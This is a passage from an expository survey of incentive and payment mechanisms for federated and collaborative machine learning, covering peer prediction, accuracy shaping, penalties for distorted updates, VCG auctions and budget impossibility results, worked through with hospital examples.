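In federated learning the organiser sees only model updates, but it can have every contributor's model label the same public scans and compare the labels. Simply rewarding agreement would again encourage everyone to answer "healthy". *Multi-task peer prediction* solves this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The organiser pays 1 if two contributors give the same label to the same scan, and deducts 1 if the first contributor's label for a second scan matches the other's label for a third.

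Suppose 10% of the scans show an illness and an honest model labels 90% of scans correctly. Paired with an honest contributor, a hospital can expect:

| Strategy | Agreement on the same scan | Agreement on different scans | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest labels | 82% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Always "healthy" | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| Every label reversed | 18% | 30% | −0.12 |

Correlated Agreement, a well-known version from 2016, uses all the reports to find which pairs of labels occur together more often than chance, and rewards those pairs whether or not the labels match. A contributor can therefore reverse every label and still collect the full reward, because "ill" from one contributor then reliably goes with "healthy" from the other. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, go back to paying only for identical labels,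 as in the table. They prove that honesty earns the most if matching labels occur together more often than chance, different labels occur together less often, and fewer than half of the contributors collude. For contributors who lie in arbitrary ways, they prove the 50% limit only for two equally common labels with symmetrical errors. With more labels, the limit depends on the kinds of errors that honest and dishonest contributors make.

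The organiser doesn't need public scans either. Training moves each number in the model up or down, and the organiser can treat every number as a yes/no question and compare the directions. Witt and colleagues tested this version in several settings:

- In a simulation, one contributor reversed the direction of its updates. Correlated Agreement paid it in full while it damaged the shared model, but the new rule paid it less than the others.
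- When contributors trained a model to read handwritten digits, rewards under both versions of the new rule were closer to exact Shapley values than those under Correlated Agreement, and took far less time to compute.
- In a factory application, five contributors trained a model on 672 images to check whether circuit boards had a component missing. One contributor with poor data received less, and the other four received similar amounts.
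- When contributors adapted language models to general, financial, medical and programming text, honest updates earned the most. Free-riders earned almost nothing, and contributors who reversed their updates had strongly negative rewards.

The attackers in these tests followed fixed scripts, so the results show that the rule penalises those particular attacks but leave open whether a contributor looking for a loophole would find one. The theory also treats effort as all or nothing, so it doesn't establish that a hospital with 2,000 scans earns more than one with 200.

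*Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) considers how to run such a scheme without a central organiser. On a blockchain, a shared public ledger, everyone can read what others submit, so a contributor could wait and copy. To prevent this, each contributor first publishes a *hash*, a short code calculated from its labels and a secret random number, which commits it to the labels without revealing them. A verifiable random draw then pairs the contributors, they reveal their labels and secret numbers, and a program on the blockchain checks these against the hashes and pays out. Nobody has implemented this design, and it doesn't settle who combines the updates into the shared model. It also relies on Correlated Agreement, which needs everyone's reports before it can pay anyone. The simpler rule in the table would remove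 that obstacle.

### When everyone tells the same lie

All these rules reward agreement, even on something false. Under the contract of Cai and colleagues, if every hospital spent nothing and reported the same made-up number, each would collect the full base of $225, whereas honest work earns no profit. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, A and B would each receive the maximum by claiming that all their patients were ill. Under the version of Clinton and colleagues' loss without a prior, hospitals that all submitted the same value would have no loss. No single hospital would then gain by switching to truthful reporting.

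Subtracting chance agreement means contributors earn nothing by always giving the same label, but it doesn't stop them from all swapping labels in the same way. Witt and colleagues point out that if every contributor called cats "dogs" and dogs "cats", their reports would agree exactly as honest ones do. They argue that no rule can distinguish the two cases without outside information.

They reply that a swap pays only if most contributors join in. If a share λ of the contributors make the same swap, honest contributors earn more than the swappers by an amount proportional to 1 − 2λ, which is positive when λ is below one half. This is reassuring for eight hospitals that can't easily coordinate a lie, or would risk their licences by doing so, but less so for a network of anonymous volunteers, where one person might control most of the accounts.

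Outside information would help too. Cai and colleagues note that if the organiser can observe a true value, it can add that value to the data it compares reports with. This requires some trusted data, which peer prediction was meant to do without.

### When a few contributors share their data

A smaller group can gain without changing any records. Suppose eight hospitals have 500 records each, and the organiser uses Clinton and colleagues' loss without a prior. If hospitals A and B exchange their data and each submits all 1,000 records, B's identical submission makes up a quarter of the data that A's is compared with. The expected loss of each falls from about 0.00038 to 0.00013, so the organiser pays more without receiving any new data.

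Removing identical records would stop this trick, but not if the hospitals disguise the copies. Committing to a hash doesn't help either, because it only prevents contributors from copying data after others have submitted it, and A and B can exchange data before then. Random pairing makes the organiser less likely to compare a contributor with its accomplice, especially in large groups.

### When an honest hospital looks like a cheat

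Clinton and colleagues assume that all contributors draw their data from the same population, but real hospitals draw from different ones. Suppose a rural clinic has older patients with larger tumours, and 40% of its records fall below a typical comparison point, compared with 50% of everyone else's. Its loss is about 0.01, nine times that of the contributor who padded 500 real questions with 500 invented ones. Collecting more data wouldn't help the clinic, because its patients really are different. As with a biased test set, the clinic could raise its payment by leaving out its most unusual patients or by inventing typical ones.

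One answer is to compare something the hospitals have in common. In Chen and colleagues' regression example, the organiser needs to model only how the outcome depends on the other measurements. Hospitals can then have quite different patients, as long as the same scan would lead to the same diagnosis everywhere.

Witt and colleagues make a similar argument for federated learning. Contributors with different data still start each round from the same shared model and try to reduce the same error. With two possible answers, each contributor's answers need only be better than random for honesty to be the best strategy. The researchers' condition held in tests on handwritten digits and news articles, including cases where each contributor had a very uneven mix of categories. Honesty therefore remains the best strategy for an unusual contributor. But uneven data changes the size of the rewards,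 so a clinic with rare cases may still earn less than a hospital with more typical patients.

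## Contributors who are paid with the model, and contributors who compete

Hospitals that can't sell patient records, or have no budget to buy them, can still reward one another with the shared model. If every hospital receives the same model, free-riding limits the eight hospitals to 10,000 records in total. The organiser can counter this by giving a weaker model to hospitals that contribute less.

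### Accuracy shaping

In the scheme that Karimireddy and colleagues call *accuracy shaping*, the organiser announces beforehand how accurate a model each hospital will get for any number of records. A hospital that contributes no more than it would have collected alone gets a model trained only on its own records. Beyond that amount, m*, the accuracy it receives rises in a straight line:

a(m*) + (c + ε)·(m − m*),

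where c is the cost of a record and ε is a tiny bonus, so that every extra record just pays for itself. The line ends where it meets the accuracy of a model trained on everybody's records, since the organiser has nothing better to offer.

In the earlier example, a record costs 0.00001 and a hospital alone collects 10,000 of them. With eight hospitals, the line meets the full model at about 25,600 records each. If the other seven collect that many, the eighth faces these choices:

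| Records contributed | Accuracy from its own data | Accuracy it receives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.617 |
| 10,000 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.650 |
| 15,000 | 0.787 | 0.800 | 0.650 |
| 25,600 | 0.825 | 0.906 | 0.650 |
| 30,000 | 0.835 | 0.906 | 0.606 |

The tiny bonus makes contributing 25,600 records the best choice for each hospital. The pool grows from 10,000 records to about 205,000, and every hospital receives the full model, so the organiser never has to carry out its threat. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no scheme can collect more data without leaving some hospital worse off than if it had worked alone.

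The hospitals themselves gain nothing from the scheme. Each has a net benefit of 0.65, the same as it had alone, whereas with 5,000 records each they would have had 0.80. The last record costs about 12 times what it is worth to all eight hospitals together. The scheme makes sense if patients benefit from accuracy in ways the hospitals don't count, and Karimireddy and colleagues argue that the gains go to the model's end users.

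Accuracy shaping can also get contributors to collect data for a task that none of them would attempt alone. If a record costs 0.00125, the eight hospitals collect about 510 records each and get a model with 0.64 accuracy, though again with no net gain. Collecting nothing is still an equilibrium, because a hospital has no reason to start if the others don't. The organiser can prevent this by committing to collect some data itself.

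### When the organiser doesn't know the costs

The slope of the line depends on the hospital's cost, so hospitals have a reason to overstate their costs. Suppose one of the eight claims that each record costs 0.00002 when the true cost is 0.00001. The organiser then offers it a steeper line, and it reaches the full model with about 16,600 records. Its net benefit rises from 0.65 to 0.74.

When a hospital's cost per record may be either low or high, Karimireddy and colleagues propose a single curve with two slopes, relating the number of records a hospital contributes to the accuracy of the model it receives. The curve first rises steeply enough to reward a high-cost hospital, then more gently, so that only a low-cost hospital wants to continue. If the two costs are 0.00001 and 0.00002 and equally likely, the slope changes at about 7,800 records. A high-cost hospital stops there and receives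 a model with an accuracy of 0.73, although the organiser could give it one of about 0.89. A low-cost hospital gains nothing by stopping there, because its net benefit is 0.65 whether it stops or continues.

So the organiser now has to use the weaker model, not just threaten to. It has to give honest high-cost hospitals a less accurate model to keep low-cost ones from imitating them. When low-cost hospitals are rare, the organiser does better to ask less of them, which leaves them with a profit that economists call *information rent*.

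### Making a weaker model

An organiser that holds the pooled records can train a weaker model on fewer of them. A hospital that contributed 15,000 records is due a model with an accuracy of 0.80, which takes about 17,800 records, so the organiser adds only 2,800 from the other hospitals. If the records stay at the hospitals, the organiser can add noise to the finished model. *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (2023) also suggests continuing to train the model on a skewed part of the data. Reaching an exact accuracy is hard with either method, and two hospitals with differently noised copies could average them to remove some of the noise.

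Federated learning has a more basic problem, because every contributor receives the current shared model in every round. A hospital that expects to be given a poor final model can keep its nearly finished copy from the round before. To prevent this, the organiser would also have to weaken the copies it sends during training, and contributors would then calculate their updates from a worse model.

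### When contributors can invent records

Under accuracy shaping, the reward depends on the number of records, so a hospital could submit 25,600 fake ones and receive the full model. Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy designed a reward that depends on what the records contain. In the simple task they study, every hospital wants to estimate the same average, such as the mean width of a tumour, from normally distributed measurements. Each wants to minimise its squared error plus the cost of its records.

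With more than four hospitals, the organiser does the following for each one:

1. It pools the other hospitals' records and picks a random sample, which it hands over unchanged.
2. It compares the average of the hospital's own submission with the average of this sample.
3. It adds random noise to each of the remaining records. The variance of the noise is α² times the squared difference between the two averages, where α is a constant fixed in advance.
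4. It hands over the noisy records and states how much noise it added.

The hospital then combines everything, giving less weight to the noisy records. A hospital that collected little data, or made it up, is likely to have an average far from the others' and so to receive nearly useless records.

Suppose there are eight hospitals, the measurements have a standard deviation of 10 mm, and each record costs 0.000001 in units of squared error. A hospital alone would again collect 10,000 records. Under the scheme, each should collect about 3,500. The table compares the results, including those of a hospital that collects 50 records and invents the rest while the others are honest:

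| | Real records | Squared error | Cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |
| Honest, under the scheme | 3,500 | 0.0081 | 0.0035 | 0.0117 |
| Inventing records, under the scheme | 50 | 0.0235 | 0.0001 | 0.0236 |
| Everyone honest, no noise added | 3,500 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.0071 |

A hospital does worse by inventing records than by not taking part. But the noise that deters invention also affects honest hospitals, because two honest averages always differ a little by chance. It more than doubles their squared error, and most of their gain from the scheme comes from collecting less data.

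Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, that no contributor does worse than it would alone, and that the total loss is at most twice the lowest possible. In this example the total is about 1.65 times the lowest, and it approaches twice the lowest as the number of hospitals grows. If hospitals have to use the estimate the organiser gives them, as when a server installs a model directly on a phone, the organiser can bring the total as close to the minimum as it likes. Like the Cramér–von Mises rule in the last section, both results depend on the other contributors being honest. They also concern averages, so they don't guarantee anything for an image classifier.

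### When collection costs differ

Chen and colleagues assume that every hospital has the same costs. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allows costs to differ and has the hospitals estimate several averages at once, so a hospital can trade records that are cheap for it for records that are expensive.

The lowest total loss is no longer a sensible target. If three hospitals want the same average and one has lower costs than the others, the total is lowest when that hospital collects all the data. Its loss is then 15% higher than if it had worked alone, so it would leave. Clinton and colleagues therefore compare their scheme with the best outcome in which every hospital does at least as well as it would alone.

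The division of work must also leave enough data to check everyone. If one hospital supplies nearly all the records of some kind, the organiser has little to compare them with. The scheme therefore makes some high-cost hospitals collect more than would be efficient, and then adds noise as before.

With m hospitals, the total loss at the honest equilibrium is at most √m times the target. When costs are similar, or more generally when sharing each kind of record separately would benefit everyone, it is at most eight times the target. These guarantees are weak for small groups. Hospitals with equal costs that didn't collaborate would have a total loss of exactly √m times the minimum, which is 2.8 times for eight hospitals. The bound of eight is lower than the loss without collaboration only when there are more than 64 hospitals.

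No scheme can do much better in the worst case. Clinton and colleagues prove that for some costs, every equilibrium of every scheme has a total loss on the order of √m times the target. They also show that the guarantee has to rely on the others being honest, because if honesty were best whatever the others did, each hospital's loss would be at least half of what it would be alone, however many hospitals joined.

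### Rivals who want one another's models to fail

So far, a contributor has had no reason to harm the others except to save money. But two private hospital chains in the same city may each gain when the other's model is worse. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, model a contributor whose reward is

(average squared error of its rivals) − λ · (its own squared error),

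where λ measures how much it cares about its own accuracy.

Dorner and colleagues start with the task of estimating an average. Each of eight hospitals sends its own average to a server, which returns the average of all eight. Suppose hospital A adds 80 to its figure. The shared result rises by 10, and A subtracts 10 and loses nothing, while its rivals are left with the error. Adding 160 would double their error, so A always has a reason to distort more, and so do the others. They prove that there is no equilibrium in which everyone's distortions are finite. As long as anyone puts some weight on the shared result, somebody gains by distorting it more.

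Collaboration still helps if hospitals avoid implausibly large lies. When each can add noise only as large as the error in its own average, collaborating cuts its expected squared error to 22% of what it would be alone, compared with 12.5% if everyone were honest. With noise three times as large, the error falls only to 59%.

To restore honesty, Dorner and colleagues charge each contributor according to how far its message mᵢ lies from the average message m̄, and share out the proceeds:

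payment by i = C · ‖mᵢ − m̄‖² − (average of C · ‖mⱼ − m̄‖² over the others).

If one of N contributors adds noise of variance v, each rival's squared error rises by v/N², but the cheat loses C·v·[(N − 1)² − 1]/N² on average. Cheating loses money when C is more than 1/[(N − 1)² − 1], or 1/48 for eight hospitals. The scheme is budget balanced, meaning that payments always sum to zero, and an honest hospital expects to pay nothing if the others are honest too. It is also better off taking part than working alone if it cares enough about its own accuracy (λ above 0.16 for eight hospitals).

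To train a model over many rounds, the organiser applies the same charge to each round's updates. The guarantee is stronger here because a large enough C keeps the noise as small as the organiser likes, whatever the others do, but it is also weaker because it covers only random noise, not updates that push the model in a chosen direction.

Dorner and colleagues simulated federated learning on FeMNIST, a set of about 818,000 handwritten characters by 3,597 writers. In each of 10,650 rounds, three random writers sent updates. A third of the writers added noise to their updates, and their reward was the final model's loss, a measure of its error, minus any penalties. With no noise, the model was 86% accurate. Noise of strength 9 raised the loss by 0.042, but a penalty constant of 0.00005 was enough to make adding it unprofitable. Even with a constant four times as large, 90% of writers paid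 less than 0.006 in total when everyone was honest.

In a second test, on the sentiment of Twitter posts, noise did more damage, raising the loss by 0.079 at a strength of only 5, so the penalties had to be larger. At the largest constant tested, the 90th percentile of honest contributors' payments was 0.034. Replacing the average update with the median, a common defence against bad updates, didn't remove the incentive to cheat, because cheaters could do as much damage by adding more noise. The penalty also worked with the median.

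Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that the payments in their scheme cancel out on average but not for each person, so an honest contributor may owe a lot through bad luck. They recommend the scheme only for firms. They also warn that contributors with unusual data may stay away, and that a group of colluders large enough to shift the average would lower its own penalties.

The organiser can instead penalise contributors without using money, by sending each one a noisy copy of the result, with more noise the further its message was from the average. Dorner and colleagues originally published this version with an error, which they found while using a language model to translate their proofs into Lean, a proof checker. The corrected theorem covers only contributors that give the shared result at least some weight, because a rival that ignores it isn't hurt by the noise and can distort its own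 messages without limit.

### Honest hospitals that want different models

*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) shows that contributors can have a reason to distort their updates just because their data differ, even if they aren't rivals. In one example, four contributors train a model with a single adjustable number. They want it to be 0, 1, 2 and 0.5 respectively, and the third cares three times as much as each of the others. Honest training settles on 1.25. If the first contributor triples its updates, training settles on 0.94, which is better for the first contributor but doubles the third's excess error.

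*Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) calculates how much a contributor gains by exaggerating its updates when the task is to estimate an average. With eight contributors, one that triples its updates eventually cuts its own squared error by 36%, and larger exaggerations cut it further.

Chakarov and colleagues charge for the size of an update instead of its distance from the average:

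payment by i = C · [ ‖mᵢ‖² − (average of ‖mⱼ‖² over the others) ].

Payments again sum to zero. If the others are honest, a contributor does best by sending a nearly truthful update, and the organiser can bring that update closer to the truth by raising C. In tests with three contributors, one of whom exaggerated, a large enough C made exaggeration unprofitable on FeMNIST, Twitter posts and Shakespeare's plays. On the Twitter data, exaggeration was barely profitable to begin with.

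But honest contributors with unusual needs end up paying the charge. When training settles on 1.25 in the example, the honest updates have sizes of 2.5, 0.5, 4.5 and 1.5. The third contributor, whom the model suits worst, pays about 17C in every further round, and the other three share the money. Dorner and colleagues' penalty would charge the same at that point, because the average update is zero. However, Chakarov and colleagues show that each contributor's total payment shrinks as more join, if the differences between them stay the same.

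The proofs also assume that contributors exaggerate their updates or add noise, but never shrink them. A contributor that sent an update of all zeros would pay the least and collect the most from the others, so the rule needs separate protection against free-riding.

Chen and Wang report that under earlier payment rules for federated learning, a contributor's total gain from exaggerating can grow without limit over a long training run. Under their own rule, the incentive to exaggerate gradually falls to zero, so the total gain stays finite however long training lasts. Contributors pay one another directly and exchange models only with their neighbours, with no central server. The final model is as accurate as if everyone had been honest, which earlier schemes of this kind did not guarantee. Chen and Wang consider the same two kinds of lie as Chakarov and colleagues, so their analysis doesn't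 cover free-riding either.

### Mixing models and money

A model can be copied freely, so rewards given as models don't have to add up to a fixed sum. If three hospitals have Shapley values of 15, 10 and 5 accuracy points, the organiser can give the first the full model, worth 30 points, and scale the others' rewards in proportion, giving them models worth 20 and 10. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) proposes measuring contributions by ratios instead of differences before scaling the rewards. Raising accuracy from 10% to 20% then counts as doubling it, while raising it from 90% to 92% counts as an increase of only about 2%.

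Money becomes useful when contributors want different things. A small clinic may want a better model than its data entitles it to, while a large hospital may already have a good model and prefer cash. *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* adds payments to accuracy shaping. A hospital that collects no more data than it would have alone gets only the model it could have trained itself. If it collects more, it gets a more accurate model and a payment for each extra record, up to a new, higher equilibrium. But the reward still depends on the number of records, so a hospital that submitted fake ones would now get cash as well as a more accurate model.

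*Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets contributors trade one for the other. Each hospital keeps its model private and shares only the model's labels for a set of public scans. A host combines these into better labels by giving each hospital's model a weight on every scan, and measures a hospital's contribution by its average weight. The hospitals then receive some of the combined labels to train on.

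Suppose three hospitals have contributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and there are 10,000 public scans. In the basic version, the third hospital gets 2,000 labels. If it also pays an amount p, measured as a share of the value of all the labels, it receives an extra share of p/(1 − 0.2). A payment of 0.2 brings it another 2,500 labels, which are worth 0.25. The other two hospitals split the payment in proportion to their contributions, receiving 0.125 and 0.075. They give up nothing in return, since the host can copy the labels freely.

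The scheme aims for fairness and willing participation but doesn't try to reward honesty. If the host gives more weight to models that seem confident, a hospital could raise its reward by exaggerating its model's confidence.

*Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which each party can join the training, buy the finished model or do without it. Buyers' payments help to reward those who train. In tests on a hardware prototype, the scheme improved total welfare by up to 352% over existing schemes and cut the extra money needed for incentives by up to 93%. The theory behind it covers only linear models.

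The option to buy matters because more participants don't always make a better model. In Li and colleagues' formula, a newcomer reduces the error from having too little data but adds error if its data differs from the others'. When every participant has the same amount of data, the formula simplifies to

error = σ² + (e − σ²)/K,

where K is the number of participants, e is the error that one participant's limited data would cause, and σ² measures how much their data differ. If e is larger than σ², every newcomer improves the model. If it is smaller, every newcomer makes it worse, and the organiser does better to sell a hospital the model than to train on its scans.

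## Where the money comes from and when it falls short

Li and colleagues' scheme raises money by selling the finished model to parties that didn't train it. Other organisers rely on a sponsor such as a health ministry, on the contributors themselves or, in some open networks, on newly issued tokens. *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2026) studies a broker who sells pooled data to buyers and passes the revenue on to contributors. Whatever the source, a rule that makes honesty profitable also determines how much money the organiser needs, which can be more than the model is worth.

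### Paying 50 for a model worth 30

In the earlier example, hospitals D and E have scans and matching diagnoses that are worth $30,000 together and nothing apart. Supplying the data costs each hospital $5,000, but the organiser doesn't know that. The model is worth building, since it brings in $30,000 at a total cost of $10,000.

The standard efficient auction is the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) mechanism. It buys the combination of datasets with the largest value minus total bids, and gives each seller its critical payment. If E bids 5, the organiser would still buy from D at any bid up to 30 − 5 = 25, so D receives 25. E receives 25 for the same reason, so the organiser pays 50 for a model worth 30.

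The shortfall also occurs at other costs. If D's cost is d and E's is e, the payments are 30 − e and 30 − d, or 60 − d − e in total. This is more than 30 whenever d + e is less than 30, which is exactly when the model is worth building. The organiser has to find an extra 30 − d − e, which is the whole gain from the collaboration. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan et al., 2025) shows that the critical payment is the smallest one that keeps sellers honest about their costs, so the organiser can't switch to a cheaper truthful payment.

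An equal Shapley split would pay each hospital 15 and balance the budget, but it would not reveal the hospitals' costs to the organiser. If D's cost were 18, the model would still be worth 7 more than it cost, but D would refuse to take part for 15. In *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?*, Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy conclude that Shapley and leave-one-out values make poor payments when costs are private.

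The organiser could ask each hospital for its cost, refund it, and split what is left equally. If both hospitals honestly report costs of 5, each gets 5 + 10 = 15. But if D claims 15, 10 is left to split, and D gets 15 + 5 = 20. If E also overstates its cost and claims 16, the claims add up to 31, which is more than the 30 available, and nobody builds the model.

### The impossibility results

In the late 1970s, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that this conflict is general. If participants' valuations can be anything, no rule that is efficient, and truthful whatever others do, can balance its books for every set of reports. (Efficient here means that the group always chooses the outcome with the highest total value minus cost.)

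Their proof starts by showing that such a rule has little freedom. It must pay D the VCG amount minus some charge, and the charge may depend on E's report but not on D's. The same holds for E with the roles reversed. Suppose the costs can be anything from 0 to 30, and consider four of the possibilities:

| D's cost | E's cost | Worth building? | Shortfall the charges must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
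| 5 | 5 | Yes | 20 |
| 5 | 28 | No | 0 |
| 28 | 5 | No | 0 |
| 28 | 28 | No | 0 |

D's charge depends on whether E's cost is 5 or 28, and E's charge depends on D's cost in the same way, so there are four charges in all. The top and bottom rows together include each charge once, and so do the two middle rows. The four charges must add up to 20 to satisfy the top and bottom rows, but to zero to satisfy the middle rows.

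A truthful equilibrium is easier to achieve, but Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that efficient trade can still require outside money when participation is voluntary. They considered one seller and one buyer who each know only their own valuation of an item. The valuations are independent and their ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile. In this setting, no rule with a truthful equilibrium can arrange a trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller, leave both willing to take part once they know their own valuations, and do without outside money.

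D and E fit this description. If E were to keep the 30, D's scans would be worth 30 minus E's own cost to it, which makes E the buyer and D the seller. Suppose each cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 30. The possible gain then averages 5, counting cases in which the model isn't worth building as zero, and a rule with the other three properties needs a subsidy of at least 5 on average. Rules that give up one of the properties do better or worse depending on which:

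| Rule | Share of the possible gain | Truthful | Willing participation | Average subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG payments | 100% | Whatever the other does | Yes | 5 |
| Charges based on the average effect of each report | 100% | If the other is honest | No | 0 |
| 15 each, if both accept | 75% | Whatever the other does | Yes | 0 |
| Refund claimed costs and split the rest | 84% | No | Yes | 0 |

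Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet devised the charges in the second row, which balance in every case. But the organiser never buys data from a hospital whose cost is 30, and that hospital would still pay in 2.5 on average, so it would rather stay away.

Under the rule in the last row, in one equilibrium each hospital claims 7.5 plus two-thirds of its cost, so a hospital with a cost of 5 claims about 10.8. The claims add up to 30 or less only if the true costs add up to 22.5 or less. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, when costs are spread evenly like this, no scheme without outside money has a larger average gain.

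### When Shapley payments don't cover the cost

The opposite failure occurs when datasets overlap. In the earlier example, hospitals A and B hold the same scans, which are worth 20, and C's scans add 10. The Shapley value pays each hospital 10. If A and B each have costs of 12, each loses 2 when both join. If only one of them joined, it would be paid 20 and make a profit of 8.

The payments total 30, which is what the model is worth, but two hospitals have together spent 24 to supply scans worth 20, and neither knew what the other would do. If they decide at the same time, and neither has a reason to expect the other to stay out, then in equilibrium each joins with a probability of 80%. Both join and lose money 64% of the time, and neither joins 4% of the time, which leaves the model without their scans.

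VCG payments work well here. The organiser buys from only one of the two and pays it 12, the other's bid. If C's cost is below 10, C receives 10, and the organiser has 8 left over. In general, VCG never pays a seller more than the value that seller's data adds to the rest of the data bought. With diminishing returns, those additions can't total more than the model is worth, so an organiser that knows the model's value needs no subsidy. It needs one when datasets complement each other, as D's and E's do.

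### What a fixed budget does to honesty payments

An organiser with a fixed budget can use the proportional-share auction, which stays within the budget by buying less data. Payments meant to keep the data honest are harder to limit. Sim and colleagues, whose mechanism pays Shapley values measured on a hidden test set, consider dividing every payment by some factor.

The obvious factor to divide by is the highest score that any contributor achieves. But a contributor's submission can affect the highest score as well as its own, so Sim and colleagues' proof of truthfulness no longer works. Truthfulness can fail even when a rival has the highest score. Suppose the organiser scores each hospital on its own data, and a hospital's data leaves only two possible test results, one twice as likely as the other. A rival will have the highest score either way, 1.0 after the likelier result and 0.5 after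 the other. Each point of the hospital's score is then worth twice as much after the less likely result, which exactly cancels the difference in likelihood, so the hospital does best to send data that makes the two results look equally likely.

If the organiser sets the factor beforehand, honesty remains the best strategy because the factor rescales every possible payment equally. Sim and colleagues suggest choosing it from past data and in discussion with the contributors. A high score can still push payments over the budget, so they also cap the payments. In a test on synthetic data with a cap of 0.06, a contributor that submitted all its data three times earned the same as an honest one, since both reached the cap.

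They conclude that under a cap, honesty still pays at least as well as any lie, but this can fail if the cap applies to each payment after the test. Such a cap limits the reward for a confident forecast but not the penalty, so a hospital can earn more by making its forecast less confident. Suppose the hospital from the earlier section, with 7 positives in 10 cases, one hidden case, and $10,000 per unit of score, has its payment capped at $2,000. Its honest forecast is 67%. It gets $2,000 instead of $2,877 if the hidden case is positive and owes $4,055 if it is negative, an average loss of $18. If it adds three invented positive records and three invented negative ones, the forecast falls to 61%. It still gets $2,000 for a positive case but owes only $2,513 for a negative one, an average gain of $496.

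Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, who designed the influence payments described earlier, took up the budget problem in *Budget-Bounded Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020). Their approach accounts for how much new data repeats what the federation already has. When contributors arrive in turn, their influences add up to the total improvement, so the payments can't exceed a fixed proportion of the model's value. A would then get 20, B would get nothing for the same scans, and C would get 10. However, each payment depends heavily on the order of arrival. Of D and E, whoever came first would get nothing and the other would get 30, so neither would want to go first.

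### Bounded and unbounded scores

Some scores, such as the logarithmic rule, have no limits. Under that rule, a contributor can lose any amount if their forecast gave almost no chance to what happened. For continuous measurements, a very precise forecast can also earn any amount. The score is undefined if the forecast ruled the result out. Chen and colleagues, whose peer prediction rule uses this score, pay nothing in that case.

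Their alternative score is for an organiser that buys new data every day. It compares a hospital's data from yesterday with the other hospitals' data from yesterday, and then with their data from today, which is unrelated and so shows how much agreement to expect by chance. With the function they suggest, the score lies between 0.5 and about 1.69, but data that carries no information about the other hospitals' data scores 1.31, which earns 68% of the full payment after rescaling.

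The Cramér–von Mises loss that Clinton and colleagues use is bounded for any data distribution, so no hospital ever owes money and the organiser never overspends. But it gives hospitals little incentive to collect more data.

Their scheme for paying hospitals to collect new data shows how expensive this can be. The buyer works out what the data is worth to it, divides that sum equally among the hospitals, and multiplies each share by 1 − αL, where L is the loss. It sets α, which can't be more than 1, so that the last record just pays for itself. Suppose it wants 2,000 scans from each of eight hospitals at $3 each, and compares a single measurement per scan. One more scan lowers the expected loss by about 1/(6 × 2,000²), so each share must be at least

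6 × 2,000² × $3 = $72 million,

for scans that cost $6,000 to collect. And because the expected loss is only about 0.0001, the buyer hands over nearly all of the $576 million.

If hospitals could owe money, the buyer could offer a base payment of about $12,900 and deduct $72 million times the loss. The deduction would average about $6,900, leaving enough to cover the cost of the scans. But roughly one honest hospital in six would end up in debt through bad luck.

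### Contributors who pay one another

Without a sponsor, any money has to come from the contributors, as it does with Dorner and colleagues' penalties. Such transfers can matter even when every hospital would benefit from collaborating. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* (2024) considers a scheme in which contributors declare the quality of their data and the organiser applies the rule that would be best if the declarations were true. In every equilibrium where contributors don't randomise, either nobody takes part or only the contributor with the worst data does. VCG payments restore the best collaboration if transfers are allowed.

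**Charging for the benefit.** *Mechanism Design for Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studies competing companies that each want a better model and may hide data to keep rivals from improving. The platform charges each company the difference between its profit in the scheme and the profit it would have made by staying out. No scheme that companies join willingly can raise more money. Hiding data doesn't help, because the platform uses the declared data to calculate what a company could have achieved alone, so a company that declares less keeps less profit.

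Suppose three private hospital chains each gain 1 for every point of their own model's quality and lose 0.25 for every point of each rival's. A chain that trains alone gets a model of quality 60. Two that pool their data each get a model of quality 72, and if all three pool their data, each gets one of quality 80.

| Situation | Profit of each chain in question |
|---|---|
| No scheme exists | 60 − 0.25 × 120 = 30 |
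| All three join, before charges | 80 − 0.25 × 160 = 40 |
| One stays out while the others pool their data | 60 − 0.25 × 144 = 24 |

The platform can charge each chain 40 − 24 = 16. Every chain is willing to join, yet each ends up with 24, less than the 30 it had before the scheme existed. The platform collects 48, although the collaboration created only 30. Similarly, in simulations by Chen and colleagues, the platform's revenue sometimes exceeded the companies' total profit.

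If no company suffers from another's better model, the scheme is efficient, truthful and individually rational, and the platform never loses money. Chen and colleagues explain that this does not contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's result, because companies can understate their data but not overstate it, since the platform checks how much of it is valid. This assumption is essential because, they note, if companies could pass off invented data as better data, every truthful scheme would have to leave them all equally well off. The company with the worst data could always imitate the one with the best.

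Competition makes it harder to achieve all four properties at once. In a simulated market with two companies, Chen and colleagues varied how much the market grew as the models improved. If it didn't grow, no scheme had all four properties. The more it grew, the more unequal the companies' amounts of data could be with such a scheme still possible. When doubling the quality of both models enlarged the market by about a quarter, a scheme existed even if one company had several thousand times as much data as the other.

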